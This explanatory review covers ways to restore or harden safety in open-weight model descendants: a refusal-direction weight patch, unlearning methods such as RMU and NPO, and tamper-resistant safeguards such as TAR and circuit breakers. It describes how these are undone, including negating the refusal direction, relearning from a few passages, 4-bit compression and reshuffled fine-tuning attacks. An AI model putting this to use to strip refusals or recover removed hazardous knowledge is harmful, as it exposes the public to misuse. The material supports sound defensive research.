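In all of these studies, the researchers made the fine-tuned models themselves. Public descendants are messier because their makers may have used several rounds of training, undocumented data or deliberate edits. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026), from Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, provides the best test so far of one patch on models like these.

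The study began with about 2,700 descendants of four small base models on Hugging Face, and filtered them by documentation quality and then by hand. The main set had 14 models, made up of the instruction-trained Llama-3.2-1B with eight relatives and Qwen3-1.7B with four. The relatives included coding assistants, a cybersecurity agent and a model whose maker had removed its refusals. Two smaller sets were used to test the patch on larger models, one with four descendants of Llama-3.1-8B and the other with four of Qwen3.5-27B. Because the selection favoured well-documented models, it can't be used to estimate how unsafe the average descendant is.

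The patch relies on a direction in the model's internal activity. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Han and Takahashi ran several thousand harmful and harmless prompts through the safe base model and recorded these lists at the last position before the answer began. For each layer they averaged the lists for harmful prompts, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction v. They then changed the weights W that write the layer's output:

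new W = W + λ × v(vᵀW)

The term v(vᵀW) is the part of the layer's output that points along v, so the formula enlarges that part by a fraction λ and leaves the rest unchanged. With λ = 0.2, the value used on the small models, a component of 5 along v becomes 6. This strengthens the model's internal signal that a prompt is harmful, which makes refusals more likely. A harmless question about poisons may carry some of the same signal, so over-refusal is a natural side effect.

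For the small models, finding the directions takes one or two minutes on a single older graphics card and requires no training. The result is an adapter that an operator can attach to any descendant of the same base model and later remove.

Han and Takahashi tested every model with and without the patch on 15 public benchmarks containing 12,538 prompts. They used about 60% of the prompts to find the directions and the rest to score the models. The benchmarks covered four abilities: resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with hacking, answering harmless requests that sound dangerous, and general knowledge and reasoning. They scored each ability out of 100, with higher always better.

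On the Llama descendants, the score for harmful requests had fallen from 55.8 to 50.9. The patch raised it to 59.3, higher than the original model's score. Averaged over all four abilities, though, the descendants had lost 4.2 points and the patch regained only 2.3, or about 55%. This is mainly because their largest loss, 9.5 points, was in general ability, which teaching a model to refuse can't restore.

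The table shows how far the patch moved each score, in points. All of the sets had lost ground on average before patching.

| Base model | Average lost before patching | Harmful requests | Hacking requests | Harmless requests | General ability | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2 | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 7.7 | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
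| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.6 | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

The small Qwen descendants refused too many harmless requests, a problem the patch was not designed to fix. On average, they resisted harmful requests slightly better than the original model, but their score for answering harmless ones had dropped by 20 points, and the patch lowered it a little more. A more aggressive version of the patch raised their resistance to hacking requests by 26.8 points but left them answering fewer than 5% of the harmless test questions. At 27 billion weights, even the milder version worsened over-refusal and general ability by more than it improved safety when all four scores count equally. An operator who cares mainly about misuse might still accept that tradeoff.

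Averages also hide models that the patch made worse. Three of the eight Llama descendants lost between 1.1 and 2.0 points overall: a coding model, the cybersecurity agent and Vikhr-Instruct. Vikhr-Instruct's loss seems to have come from the choice of harmless prompts used to find the direction. When Han and Takahashi replaced these with everyday instructions, its loss of 1.8 points became a gain of 0.5. The details of making a patch may therefore matter as much as the general method.

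They also ran the 2024 safety vector on the same eight Llama descendants. It raised the score for harmful requests by 5.9 points, less than their own patch did, but it slightly reduced over-refusal, and the two methods tied on the overall average at 2.3. Plain subtraction still performs well on public models after two years of new methods. Its gain there looks modest beside the results Bhardwaj and colleagues got on descendants they made themselves, although the tests differ.

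### How far to trust the numbers

The 4.9 and 8.5 are best treated as rough. One of the eight Llama "descendants" is really the pretrained model from before instruction training, and it scored 17.5 points below the instruction-trained version on harmful requests. Without it, the average fall is about 3.1 points. The model whose maker had removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original, which suggests that the test did not reliably separate safe small models from unsafe ones. Every model also received an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which many operators may not include.

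The grading was noisy too. Three AI models graded each answer by majority vote, but all three agreed on only 22.4% of items. On the small models, using a single judge could turn the measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the sizes of their results as indicating only the direction of the effect.

They do not claim that the patch withstands an adversary who adapts to it. They fixed their prompts in advance and did not search for jailbreaks against the patched models or try to alter the weights. Setting λ to −1 in the same formula deletes the component along v, which is a known way to remove a model's refusals. They therefore plan to review the adapters for misuse before releasing them. This probably protects little, because anyone with the public base model could find a similar direction in minutes.

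### Who gets repaired

Patching most clearly benefits customers of hosted fine-tuning services. The provider can patch every customer's version, and customers can't remove the patch. Li and colleagues designed TRACE for this setting and estimate that it takes about half a second to install per model. It could be especially useful for old versions that customers can no longer retrain, which will include many of OpenAI's from January 2027.

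People who download models can benefit as well, if they want the fix. A small company with a contract-summarising model no longer needs the original training data or a machine that can retrain the model, but it does need to know the model's base, find a patch for that base and check the result. The three Llama descendants that got worse show why checking matters, and Han and Takahashi advise against relying on an untested patch where the stakes are high. Much of the work of repair therefore moves from training to testing, and a company with one chatbot may be no better equipped to test a model than to retrain it.

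A patch changes nothing for people who removed a model's refusals on purpose, because they have no reason to install it. Anyone who receives a patched model's weights can also subtract the patch.

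## Can dangerous knowledge be removed after training?

Patches that strengthen a model's refusals leave its dangerous knowledge in place. Unlearning is an attempt to remove that knowledge by training the finished model further until it can no longer answer questions about, for example, making a virus more contagious. Developers hope this leaves nothing dangerous for a jailbreak to uncover.

*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of unlearning to European privacy law, which gives people a right to have companies delete their data. A company that has trained a model on that data then needs a way to delete it from the model too. Dangerous knowledge is harder to remove. A privacy request identifies the records to delete, but nobody can list every text from which a model learned virology, and much of that virology is worth keeping.

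### Exact and approximate unlearning

Exact unlearning means training a new model from scratch on all the original data except the part to forget, which researchers call the forget set. Researchers use the result as the standard for other methods to match. Exact unlearning requires a whole pretraining run, and someone must first find the dangerous passages in an enormous body of text.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves roughly as it would if it had been retrained without the dangerous data. This takes far less compute than retraining, and a few hundred small updates can be enough.

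Two models can behave alike and still differ in what their weights contain. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter condition for removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If the true year had been 1949, the training data and the original weights would have been different. A method has removed the fact only if the weights after unlearning would be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness in any training run. Formally, the condition is I(U(θ); Y) = 0, meaning that the unlearned weights U(θ) carry no information about the answer Y. A model that stops giving the year but still stores it in its weights would fail this test.

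### How three methods work

Most approximate methods use a forget set and a retain set, a sample of text on which the model's behavior should not change. The methods differ in their loss, the quantity that training minimizes. In ordinary training, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next word. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6.

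Gradient difference reverses this for the forget set:

loss = α × (loss on retain set) − (loss on forget set)

Because of the minus sign, training raises the loss on the forget set, which makes those texts less probable. The number α (alpha) sets how much weight training gives to preserving everything else. With α = 0, the method is called gradient ascent. Gradient ascent can severely damage the model's other abilities, because the loss on the forget set has no upper limit and training can keep raising it long after the model has stopped producing those texts.

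Negative preference optimization (NPO) makes the push fade. It compares p, the probability that the model now gives to an answer in the forget set, with p₀, the probability that the original model gave to it:

loss = (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

The loss approaches zero as p does, so pushing p lower gains less and less. With β (beta) set to 1, the push starts out as strong as in gradient ascent. It drops to 18% of that strength once the answer is a tenth as probable as before, and to 2% at a hundredth. A larger β makes the push fade sooner. Researchers often add a retain term to this method too.

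RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, works on the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it with this loss:

loss = average of ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α × average of ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the list of numbers that one chosen layer produces as the model reads a word, and h₀ is the list the original model produces for the same word. The double bars and the square mean squaring each entry of the difference between two lists and adding up the results. The direction u is a list of random numbers, scaled to length 1 and kept fixed throughout, and c sets how far to stretch it.

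The first term pushes the activity for every dangerous passage towards the same large, meaningless pattern, which later layers cannot easily use. The second term keeps the activity for harmless text where it was. Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles as the harmless text and changed weights in only three layers.

### Scores before and after

Li and colleagues also created WMDP, the test much of this research still relies on. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to develop. The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need, but are not sensitive themselves. Each has four choices, so random guessing scores about 25%.

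The table shows the percentage of questions that three open models answered correctly before and after unlearning with RMU. The models were among the best for their size in early 2024. MMLU is a broad exam, also with four choices per question, that includes introductory virology and computer security.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP hacking | MMLU overall | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
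|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 65.0 → 45.0 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 80.0 → 58.0 |

RMU lowered scores on the dangerous subjects most of the way to the level of random guessing, while reducing overall ability by at most two points. It did much better than earlier methods. One of these, SCRUB, left Zephyr with 43.8% on WMDP biology and cut its conversation score from 7.33 to 1.43. RMU cut the conversation score only to 7.10.

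Unlearning mostly damaged knowledge of subjects close to the one being removed. Afterwards, the Yi model did no better than chance on introductory virology. Li and colleagues suggest that a company that hosts its model can limit this damage by giving the public the unlearned version and giving vetted virologists or security staff the original. They did not apply unlearning to chemistry because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

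"The WMDP Benchmark" also tested Zephyr on 122 biology questions judged too sensitive to publish. Zephyr's scores on these were close to its scores on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so WMDP seems to be a reasonable stand-in for more dangerous knowledge of the same kind.

### Getting the knowledge back

Li and colleagues found some evidence that RMU did more than hide what a model had learned. A simple classifier trained to read the answers from the unlearned models' internal activity did only slightly better than chance. They also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on one question from each subject. The search jailbroke the original Yi model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours.

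However, fine-tuning an unlearned model on the hacking texts from the forget set restored its score. The researchers considered this outside the method's purpose, since a company that hosts its model can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning.

When an unlearned model recovers knowledge after fine-tuning, the result is hard to interpret if the fine-tuning texts contained that knowledge, because the model might have learned it again. Deeb and Roger designed an experiment to test whether the knowledge had stayed in the weights. They chose unrelated facts, such as the years of unconnected events in the twentieth century, and made a Llama 3 model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on 628 of the facts and tested it on another 157. Learning the year of one event doesn't help to date another, so any improvement on the 157 must come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

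After retraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy of the original model given the same retraining. This held for gradient difference, RMU and a method that trains the model on wrong answers. It also held for all three kinds of fact that the model had learned in pretraining, including WMDP questions, as long as the unlearning had reduced general accuracy by no more than 5%.

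Most of the knowledge was still there, but the 88% recovery rate slightly overstates how much, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60% on a four-choice test, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score about 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 53%, which closes 79% of the gap between guessing and the original score.

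Deeb and Roger ran the same test on made-up birthdays they had taught the model by fine-tuning. The results suggest that facts learned this way are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Many studies of unlearning use invented facts like these, so they may make a method look more durable than it would be in practice.

### A handful of examples

Very little retraining is needed to bring back the removed knowledge. In *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, Tian and Zhou fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr on a few passages from the forget set, the text the models had been trained to forget, and then tested them on the WMDP biology questions. Before unlearning, Zephyr had answered 64.6% correctly.

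| Unlearning method | Before retraining | After 5 passages | After 10 | After 15 | After 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27.9% | 53.5% | 60.8% | 60.9% | 63.6% |
| NPO | 30.0% | 47.5% | 53.0% | 57.5% | 64.0% |
| RMU | 29.1% | 40.8% | 48.4% | 62.4% | 63.9% |
| ALMPU | 29.9% | 29.1% | 33.3% | 38.6% | 57.8% |

Fifteen passages undid RMU almost completely. They could hardly have contained the answers to a whole biology exam, so most of the recovered score must reflect knowledge the model had kept. During unlearning, Tian and Zhou's own method, ALMPU, disturbs the parts of the model that respond most to dangerous text, so that the forgetting has to withstand interference. It delayed recovery considerably, but fifty passages still brought back most of the score.

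None of several other proposed defences consistently withstood relearning in work by Che and colleagues, cited in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025).

### Topic or wording?

An attacker may not have any of the forget set. Hu and colleagues therefore retrained unlearned models on public text about loosely related general subjects, after checking that it contained no answers to their test questions. They removed the multiple-choice options from 70 WMDP questions and had a language model grade the written answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr model averaged 5.92. Versions unlearned using small adapters scored between 1 and 1.67, and retraining raised their scores to between 5.08 and 5.2.

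A toy experiment by the same researchers suggests how this happens. They trained a model on lists of first names that repeated the pair "Anthony Mark", made it unlearn the lists, and then retrained it on fragments that stopped at "Anthony". With seven repetitions in the original lists, the model produced "Anthony Mark" again in every test. With three it did so in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Unlearning had made both names less likely but had left the link between them, so retraining on "Anthony" also brought back "Mark".

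Hu and colleagues attributed such recovery to related subject matter. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* that similar sentence structure matters more. They took a Llama 2 model that had learned about fictitious authors, made it unlearn ten of them, and tested whether it could still give their full names. They retrained some models on other questions about the same authors, such as where each was born, and others on questions that asked for the full names of different authors.

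After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training the model on questions about the same authors restored none of the forgotten names, even though the questions contained those names. Training it on questions about different authors restored the names after a few updates.

Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the wording of the forgotten answers. Nearly all of them used a phrase like "The full name of the author is", and unlearning had lowered the probability of that phrase much more than that of the names. Once retraining restored the phrase, the model could give the names again. Refusals are fragile for a similar reason, since they also depend heavily on the first few words of an answer.

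This account fits a result from the experiment with first names, in which English text ending in "Anthony" restored the pair in every test, but Japanese text ending in the same name did so in only 9%.

The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to reword the forget set in many ways before unlearning. When Yoon and colleagues did this, no names came back after 50 steps of unlearning, and the model kept more of its other knowledge. But their main tests used invented authors and very uniform questions. Real knowledge of virology comes from thousands of differently worded papers, so phrasing may matter less and rewording may help less.

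If wording matters this much, a company that offers fine-tuning can't rely on screening customers' examples for dangerous topics, because harmless examples with the right structure would get through.

Retraining on unrelated text restores the removed knowledge in some cases but not others. When Tian and Zhou retrained on 500 Wikipedia passages, the NPO model's score on WMDP biology rose to 60.2%, while the RMU model's stayed near 31%. But the retain set included Wikipedia, so RMU had already trained the model to keep its internal activity steady on such text. In an informal analysis of Llama 3 models, retraining on school maths problems raised the RMU model's score from 28% to 70%, compared with 73% for the original model.

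### Return through compression

Removed knowledge can also come back when people shrink a model, even if no one is trying to recover it. They often shrink models by storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which rounds it to one of 16 values.

Suppose the permitted values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning moves a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both numbers round to 0.3, so after compression the unlearned model has the same weight as the original. Compression would have preserved a change to 0.38, which rounds to 0.4.

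Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024 that compression to 4 bits restores a substantial part of what models have unlearned. In a small replication with fictitious authors, the original model gave correct answers an average probability of 99%, and a model trained without those authors gave them 10%. Unlearning with gradient difference lowered the figure to 3%, but compression raised it to 67%. After unlearning with RMU, compression raised it from 7% to 65%. A variant of NPO did better, with a rise from 9% to only 21%, probably because it had changed the weights about twice as much as gradient difference. Compression to 8 bits made almost no difference for any of the three methods.

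A developer that tests only the full-size model could release it after it passes every unlearning test and never find out that the compressed copies people run would fail.

### When a correct answer is not knowledge

Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much knowledge has come back, because a model may pick the right letter without being able to explain why. The informal analysis of Llama 3 tested this on two models unlearned by RMU or a variant of it. Removing one direction from their internal activity raised their WMDP biology scores from 28% to 54% and from 34% to 58%. The analyst then read the models' explanations for a sample of the changed answers. Only 40% of the recovered answers in one model and 47% in the other appeared genuine. In the rest, the explanation contradicted the answer or didn't support it.

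Even on questions the two models had answered correctly all along, only 60–63% of the explanations held up, so some of the incoherence was damage from the unlearning itself. The incoherent explanations therefore don't mean that half the knowledge was missing.

Hu and colleagues found a similar problem with RMU. They could easily restore the model's multiple-choice answers but not its ability to complete sentences. This matters in practice because someone who wants instructions needs coherent text. With the other methods, written answers recovered almost fully, so the caution applies mainly to RMU.

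### Suppressed or deleted?

The leading account of these results is that unlearning suppresses knowledge without deleting it. Under this account, the knowledge remains in the original weights, and unlearning adds a change to them that interferes with its use. Retraining the model or rounding its weights can undo that change.

Qian and colleagues describe D as an inhibitor, a single mechanism that blocks everything in the forget set. This would explain why retraining on one part of the set also unblocks the rest.

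*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a little retraining would improve any model's score, even if the model had never had the knowledge. The experiment used image classifiers. After approximate unlearning, accuracy on the forgotten images was around 50%. Fine-tuning on only the images the model was meant to keep raised it to nearly 100%. A model trained from scratch without the forgotten images stayed at 50%. Language models may behave differently, but the comparison is unusually clean because it includes a model that never had the knowledge.

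Suppression of this kind differs from refusal. In the informal analysis, disabling refusals restored no knowledge in the one unlearned model where the analyst could do it cleanly. Yoon and colleagues found that models trained to refuse questions about the forget set were far more vulnerable to retraining than unlearned ones. Unlearning therefore adds some protection, especially on hosted models, where users can send prompts but can't change the weights.

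### Attempts at more lasting removal

If small changes are easy to cancel, larger ones might last longer. Siddiqui and colleagues found that they could predict a model's resistance to relearning from the distance between its original and unlearned weights, and from whether performance collapsed along the straight line between them. So they designed methods that push the weights further away, and these resisted relearning better than any earlier method in their image tests.

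*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) describes a more drastic way to move a model's weights away from their trained values, by repeatedly blending them with random ones. If each blend were 10% random, only about 35% of each original weight would remain after ten rounds. Blending also damages the model's grammar, arithmetic and other abilities, which are stored in the same weights, so training has to repair them along the way.

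Qian and colleagues instead try to create several inhibitors, so that removing one leaves others in place. They split the forget set into parts A, B and C. They first train the model to unlearn A while keeping B and C, then to unlearn A and B while keeping C, and finally to unlearn all three.

On WMDP, retraining an ordinary RMU model on texts from C brought its accuracy on A back to 50%, compared with only 36% with layering. But layering didn't protect C in the same way, since retraining on A brought accuracy on C back to 54% with layering and 49% without it. A developer might therefore put the most dangerous material in A, although Qian and colleagues split their questions at random and did not test this. Layering also takes more computing and needs careful tuning at every stage, and it becomes harder with more parts because the model has to distinguish each part from all the others.

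Lee and colleagues proposed in 2025 to replace the old weights. They use the unlearned model as a teacher and train a second model, the student, to reproduce its outputs, a process called distillation. A student that starts from random weights can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal, so it can't learn the suppressed knowledge if those outputs never reveal it.

The drawback is that the student has to learn language and everything else from the beginning, which takes another large training run. To save computing, the student can start as a copy of the teacher with random noise mixed into its weights. More noise destroys more of the hidden knowledge, which makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but it also destroys more of the useful knowledge, which further training then has to restore. As the noise increases, the computing required approaches that of training a new model. Distillation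 still has an advantage over exact unlearning because nobody has to find every dangerous passage in the original training data.

### Copies made before unlearning

Even a perfect unlearning method would not change existing copies of the old weights. A company that hosts its model can replace those copies, and it can run unlearning on each customer's fine-tuned version after the customer finishes training, so that no later fine-tuning reverses the effect. The company also controls compression and can test the compressed version before anyone uses it.

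Unlearning is more effective for an open-weight model if it happens before release, because anyone who wants the knowledge then has to do some retraining, though perhaps only a little. If it happens after release, they can avoid retraining by using an original copy or a model derived from one before the unlearning. Someone could try adding the change D to those derived models as a patch, like a safety vector.

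Few operators would have a reason to install an update that removes dangerous knowledge. A company that uses a model to summarise contracts gains nothing from removing virology knowledge from the model, and a medical company might lose knowledge it needs.

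## Can a safeguard be made to survive further training?

When a developer re-releases an open-weight model with a fix in its weights, the fix has to withstand fine-tuning by anyone who downloads the model. Ordinary refusals can disappear after a few fine-tuning steps, and knowledge removed by unlearning returns after a little retraining. Researchers have therefore tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to be hard to train away. So far, these safeguards have done much better in tests by the researchers who built them than in independent tests.

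### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). It improves how a model will behave after someone attacks it, whereas ordinary safety training improves how the model behaves as it stands.

It starts from a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. Each round of training makes a copy, fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps as an attacker would, and measures how dangerous the copy has become. It then adjusts the original so that the same kind of attack would achieve less. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds. In symbols, they looked for the weights θ that minimise

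λ₁ × average over attacks of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model's weights after a simulated attack, and L_TR is high when the attacked model is dangerous. L_retain is high when the unattacked model has become worse at predicting harmless text, or when its internal activity on that text has changed. The two λs set the balance between durability and usefulness. When the safeguard targeted dangerous knowledge, they were 4 and 1.

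Calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of 64 further training steps would take far too much computing. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights, so it finds the adjustment that would make the attacked copy safer and applies it to the original.

The choice of L_TR mattered a lot. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried making dangerous text as improbable as possible for the attacked copy, but the model learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker quickly recovered. When they instead trained the attacked copy to spread its probability over many possible next words, the simulated attacks failed from beginning to end.

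TAR was tested on a Llama 3 model with 28 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 1,000 steps long. After these attacks, the model answered 31.3% of WMDP's biology questions correctly on average, where guessing gives 25%. A model trained to unlearn this material with RMU recovered to 57.7%. But TAR weakened the model on other subjects more than RMU did. Before any attack, the TAR model scored 54.9% on general subjects outside biology, compared with 65.8% for the RMU model. TAR was also less effective at protecting refusals. After tampering, 63.9% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

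### Interrupting a harmful answer

Circuit breaking, which Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, acts on the internal activity that produces a harmful answer. It resembles RMU, but instead of pushing that activity towards a random pattern, it turns the activity away from its original direction:

rerouting loss = max(0, cosine similarity of new and original activity)

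Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training with the rerouting loss on harmful answers therefore continues until the new activity is at right angles to the old, and later layers can no longer use that activity to finish the answer. A second loss keeps the activity for ordinary conversations and proper refusals close to what it was. Training concentrates on the rerouting loss at first and gives both losses equal weight by the end.

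The wording of a request matters much less because the interruption happens while the model is writing. In a Llama 3 model, circuit breaking reduced the average success rate of harmful requests from 38.1% to 3.8% across plain requests and nine kinds of attack. The model's conversation score fell only slightly, from 8.05 to 8.00.

None of those attacks changed the weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a circuit-broken Llama 3 model, jailbreaks succeeded 84.8% of the time, more often than against the model with ordinary refusal training. Circuit breaking may still be a good safeguard for a hosted model, but it is a poor choice for a re-released model whose safeguards have to survive further training.

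### Locking one component

An attacker can still change every weight under both methods. *Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) considers a release in which people can train most of the weights but can't alter one small component, the Unidirectional Safety Gate.

During training, activity passes forwards through the model's layers to produce an answer, and a correction signal then passes backwards to adjust the weights. The gate sits after the last layer. It lets activity pass forwards but blocks the correction signal when an example looks harmful, so the layers learn nothing from that example.

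If h is the list of numbers arriving at the gate, the gate first computes

output = (h W hᵀ) × h

where the part in brackets is a single number. The developer chooses the fixed table of numbers W so that hW is zero for the harmful examples in its collection. Every term in the correction signal contains hW, so the signal disappears too.

A second part of the gate undoes the multiplication to keep the model's answers the same. Suppose the number in brackets is 2, so the output is 2h. Putting 2h through the bracketed formula gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, whose cube root is 2. Dividing the output by 2 then recovers h. This fails if hW is exactly zero, because the output is also zero and h can't be recovered. In practice, the target is therefore a value near zero, and the gate blocks the signal whenever the size of hW relative to h is below a threshold.

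Huang and colleagues tested the gate on two models with three sets of harmful examples. Fine-tuning an undefended Llama model on one set raised its rate of harmful answers from 1% to 74%. With the gate, the rate stayed at 1%, and it didn't change in the other five pairings of model and example set either. The gate let all harmless examples through in four pairings, but only 79% and 69% in the two that used the hardest set. An honest company might therefore find that its model learned nothing from almost a third of its data.

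This was an easy test for the gate. In four of the six settings, the 100 harmful examples in the attack were the ones the researchers had used to build the gate. In the other two, they had set the threshold to cover the attacker's data. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar harmful examples can get past the gate, and that enough training on them can breach it. A developer can't solve this simply by collecting more examples, because each new one restricts the choice of W until no suitable W is left. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) sets the harder goal of stopping a released model from acquiring a chosen ability even from new data.

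Huang and colleagues mostly assume that the lock will hold. They exclude attacks that remove or bypass the gate, and suggest merging it with neighbouring calculations to make removal harder. But they designed the gate to leave the model's answers unchanged, so the model can work without it. A company with its own fine-tuning service can enforce the lock because it keeps the weights, but enforcement is much harder when the weights are in a file that anyone can edit.

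### How a weak defence can pass its tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined TAR and an earlier defence, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal activity on harmful questions towards random noise. RepNoise's inventors had reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after it was fine-tuned on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

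That test had always presented the examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. At two of the three training speeds, the worst run left the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. TAR's results also varied between runs. Its developers had reported that two particular attacks recovered no biology knowledge and a third brought the WMDP score to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the most successful run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score. The published figures were within the range of the new ones, so they were accurate but came from runs that happened to favour the defence.

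The training software mattered as well. RepNoise did no better than no defence when Qi and colleagues replaced its inventors' code with a widely used standard program. Small changes to the training schedule reliably defeated TAR. TAR seems to have worked largely by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, the same weakness that Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid through their choice of loss function.

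In another case, an early TAR model's safeguard failed without any attack. The model scored around 25% on WMDP biology when it was graded only on the probabilities it gave the letters A to D. Qi and colleagues asked the same questions in the model's usual chat format, read its full answers, and found that more than 45% were correct. A later version of TAR fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

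Harmless training data could also undo both defences. For RepNoise, training on 100 harmless examples restored much of the harmful behaviour, which suggests that the defence had suppressed the harmful knowledge without removing it.

Qi and colleagues also object to averaging results over many attacks. Of the 28 biology attacks used to test TAR, 20 were variations on one approach with the same data. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model scoring 28% and two restore it to 65%. The average is about 31%, which looks like success, but anyone who finds one of the two gets a model that scores 65%. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves reported that two of the 28 attacks defeated TAR.

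### Twenty-one models, nine kinds of tampering

Different teams had tested their defences with different attacks and scores, so the defences were hard to compare. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Six were forms of harmful fine-tuning, two were forms of harmless fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity as it ran.

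For each pairing of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the model's score on a general exam by more than a tenth. Without this limit, some attacks badly damaged the model's general abilities. One Qwen model's exam score fell from 59% to 18%, which would have left it little help to a criminal.

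All 21 models gave harmful answers under at least one attack, scoring above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how compliant, specific and convincing such answers are. The worst result for an ordinary Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights was 0.88. TAR lowered this to about 0.76, but even before tampering the TAR model scored only 18% on the general exam, compared with about 45% for the ordinary one. Part of the gap came from answers in the wrong format, and allowing for these raised TAR's score to 24%.

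CRL, a method derived from circuit breaking, kept the model's abilities but left worst-case harmfulness almost unchanged at 0.87. It did help against accidental damage, reducing average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

In a smaller set of tests, larger models were no more resistant to harmful fine-tuning. It brought a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to 0.86 and a Llama model with 70 billion to 0.93.

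In the February 2026 version of their benchmark paper, Hossain and colleagues named a defence called Triplet as a leading one. In the August version, they no longer do so and conclude that current defences largely fail. More generally, attackers have defeated many recent defences by adapting to them. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers find that the best withstand several hundred.

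### Measuring the whole attack

A safeguard that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both models end up equally dangerous. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test a model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they compute

resistance = safety × capability

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. Multiplying the two prevents a model from earning a high score by being safe but useless. The final score is the area under the resistance curve.

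The table shows the resistance of three invented models at each step. The first has a capability of 0.6 throughout and a safety of 0.7, which falls to 0.4 between steps 300 and 400. The second is the same except that its safety falls between steps 0 and 100. The third keeps a safety of 0.8 but has a capability of only 0.2. Averaging each pair of neighbouring values and then averaging the five results gives the area, with the whole attack treated as one unit long.

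| Model | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails late | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.366 |
| Fails early | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.258 |
| Safe but weak | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.160 |

A test at the start and end alone would rate the first two models equally.

Of the 11 real models that Dahlgren and Muhamed tested, TAR scored lowest, at around 0.15. An ordinary Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316 and the best of the defended models scored 0.321, a difference too small to mean much because each test had only 100 questions.

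TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means the model answered only about 8% of the dangerous questions correctly, far fewer than it would have by guessing. It was probably failing to give readable answers, which would fit the finding by Hossain and colleagues that it left out the required letter in 22% of its exam answers. Its knowledge, both dangerous and harmless, may be greater than these scores suggest.

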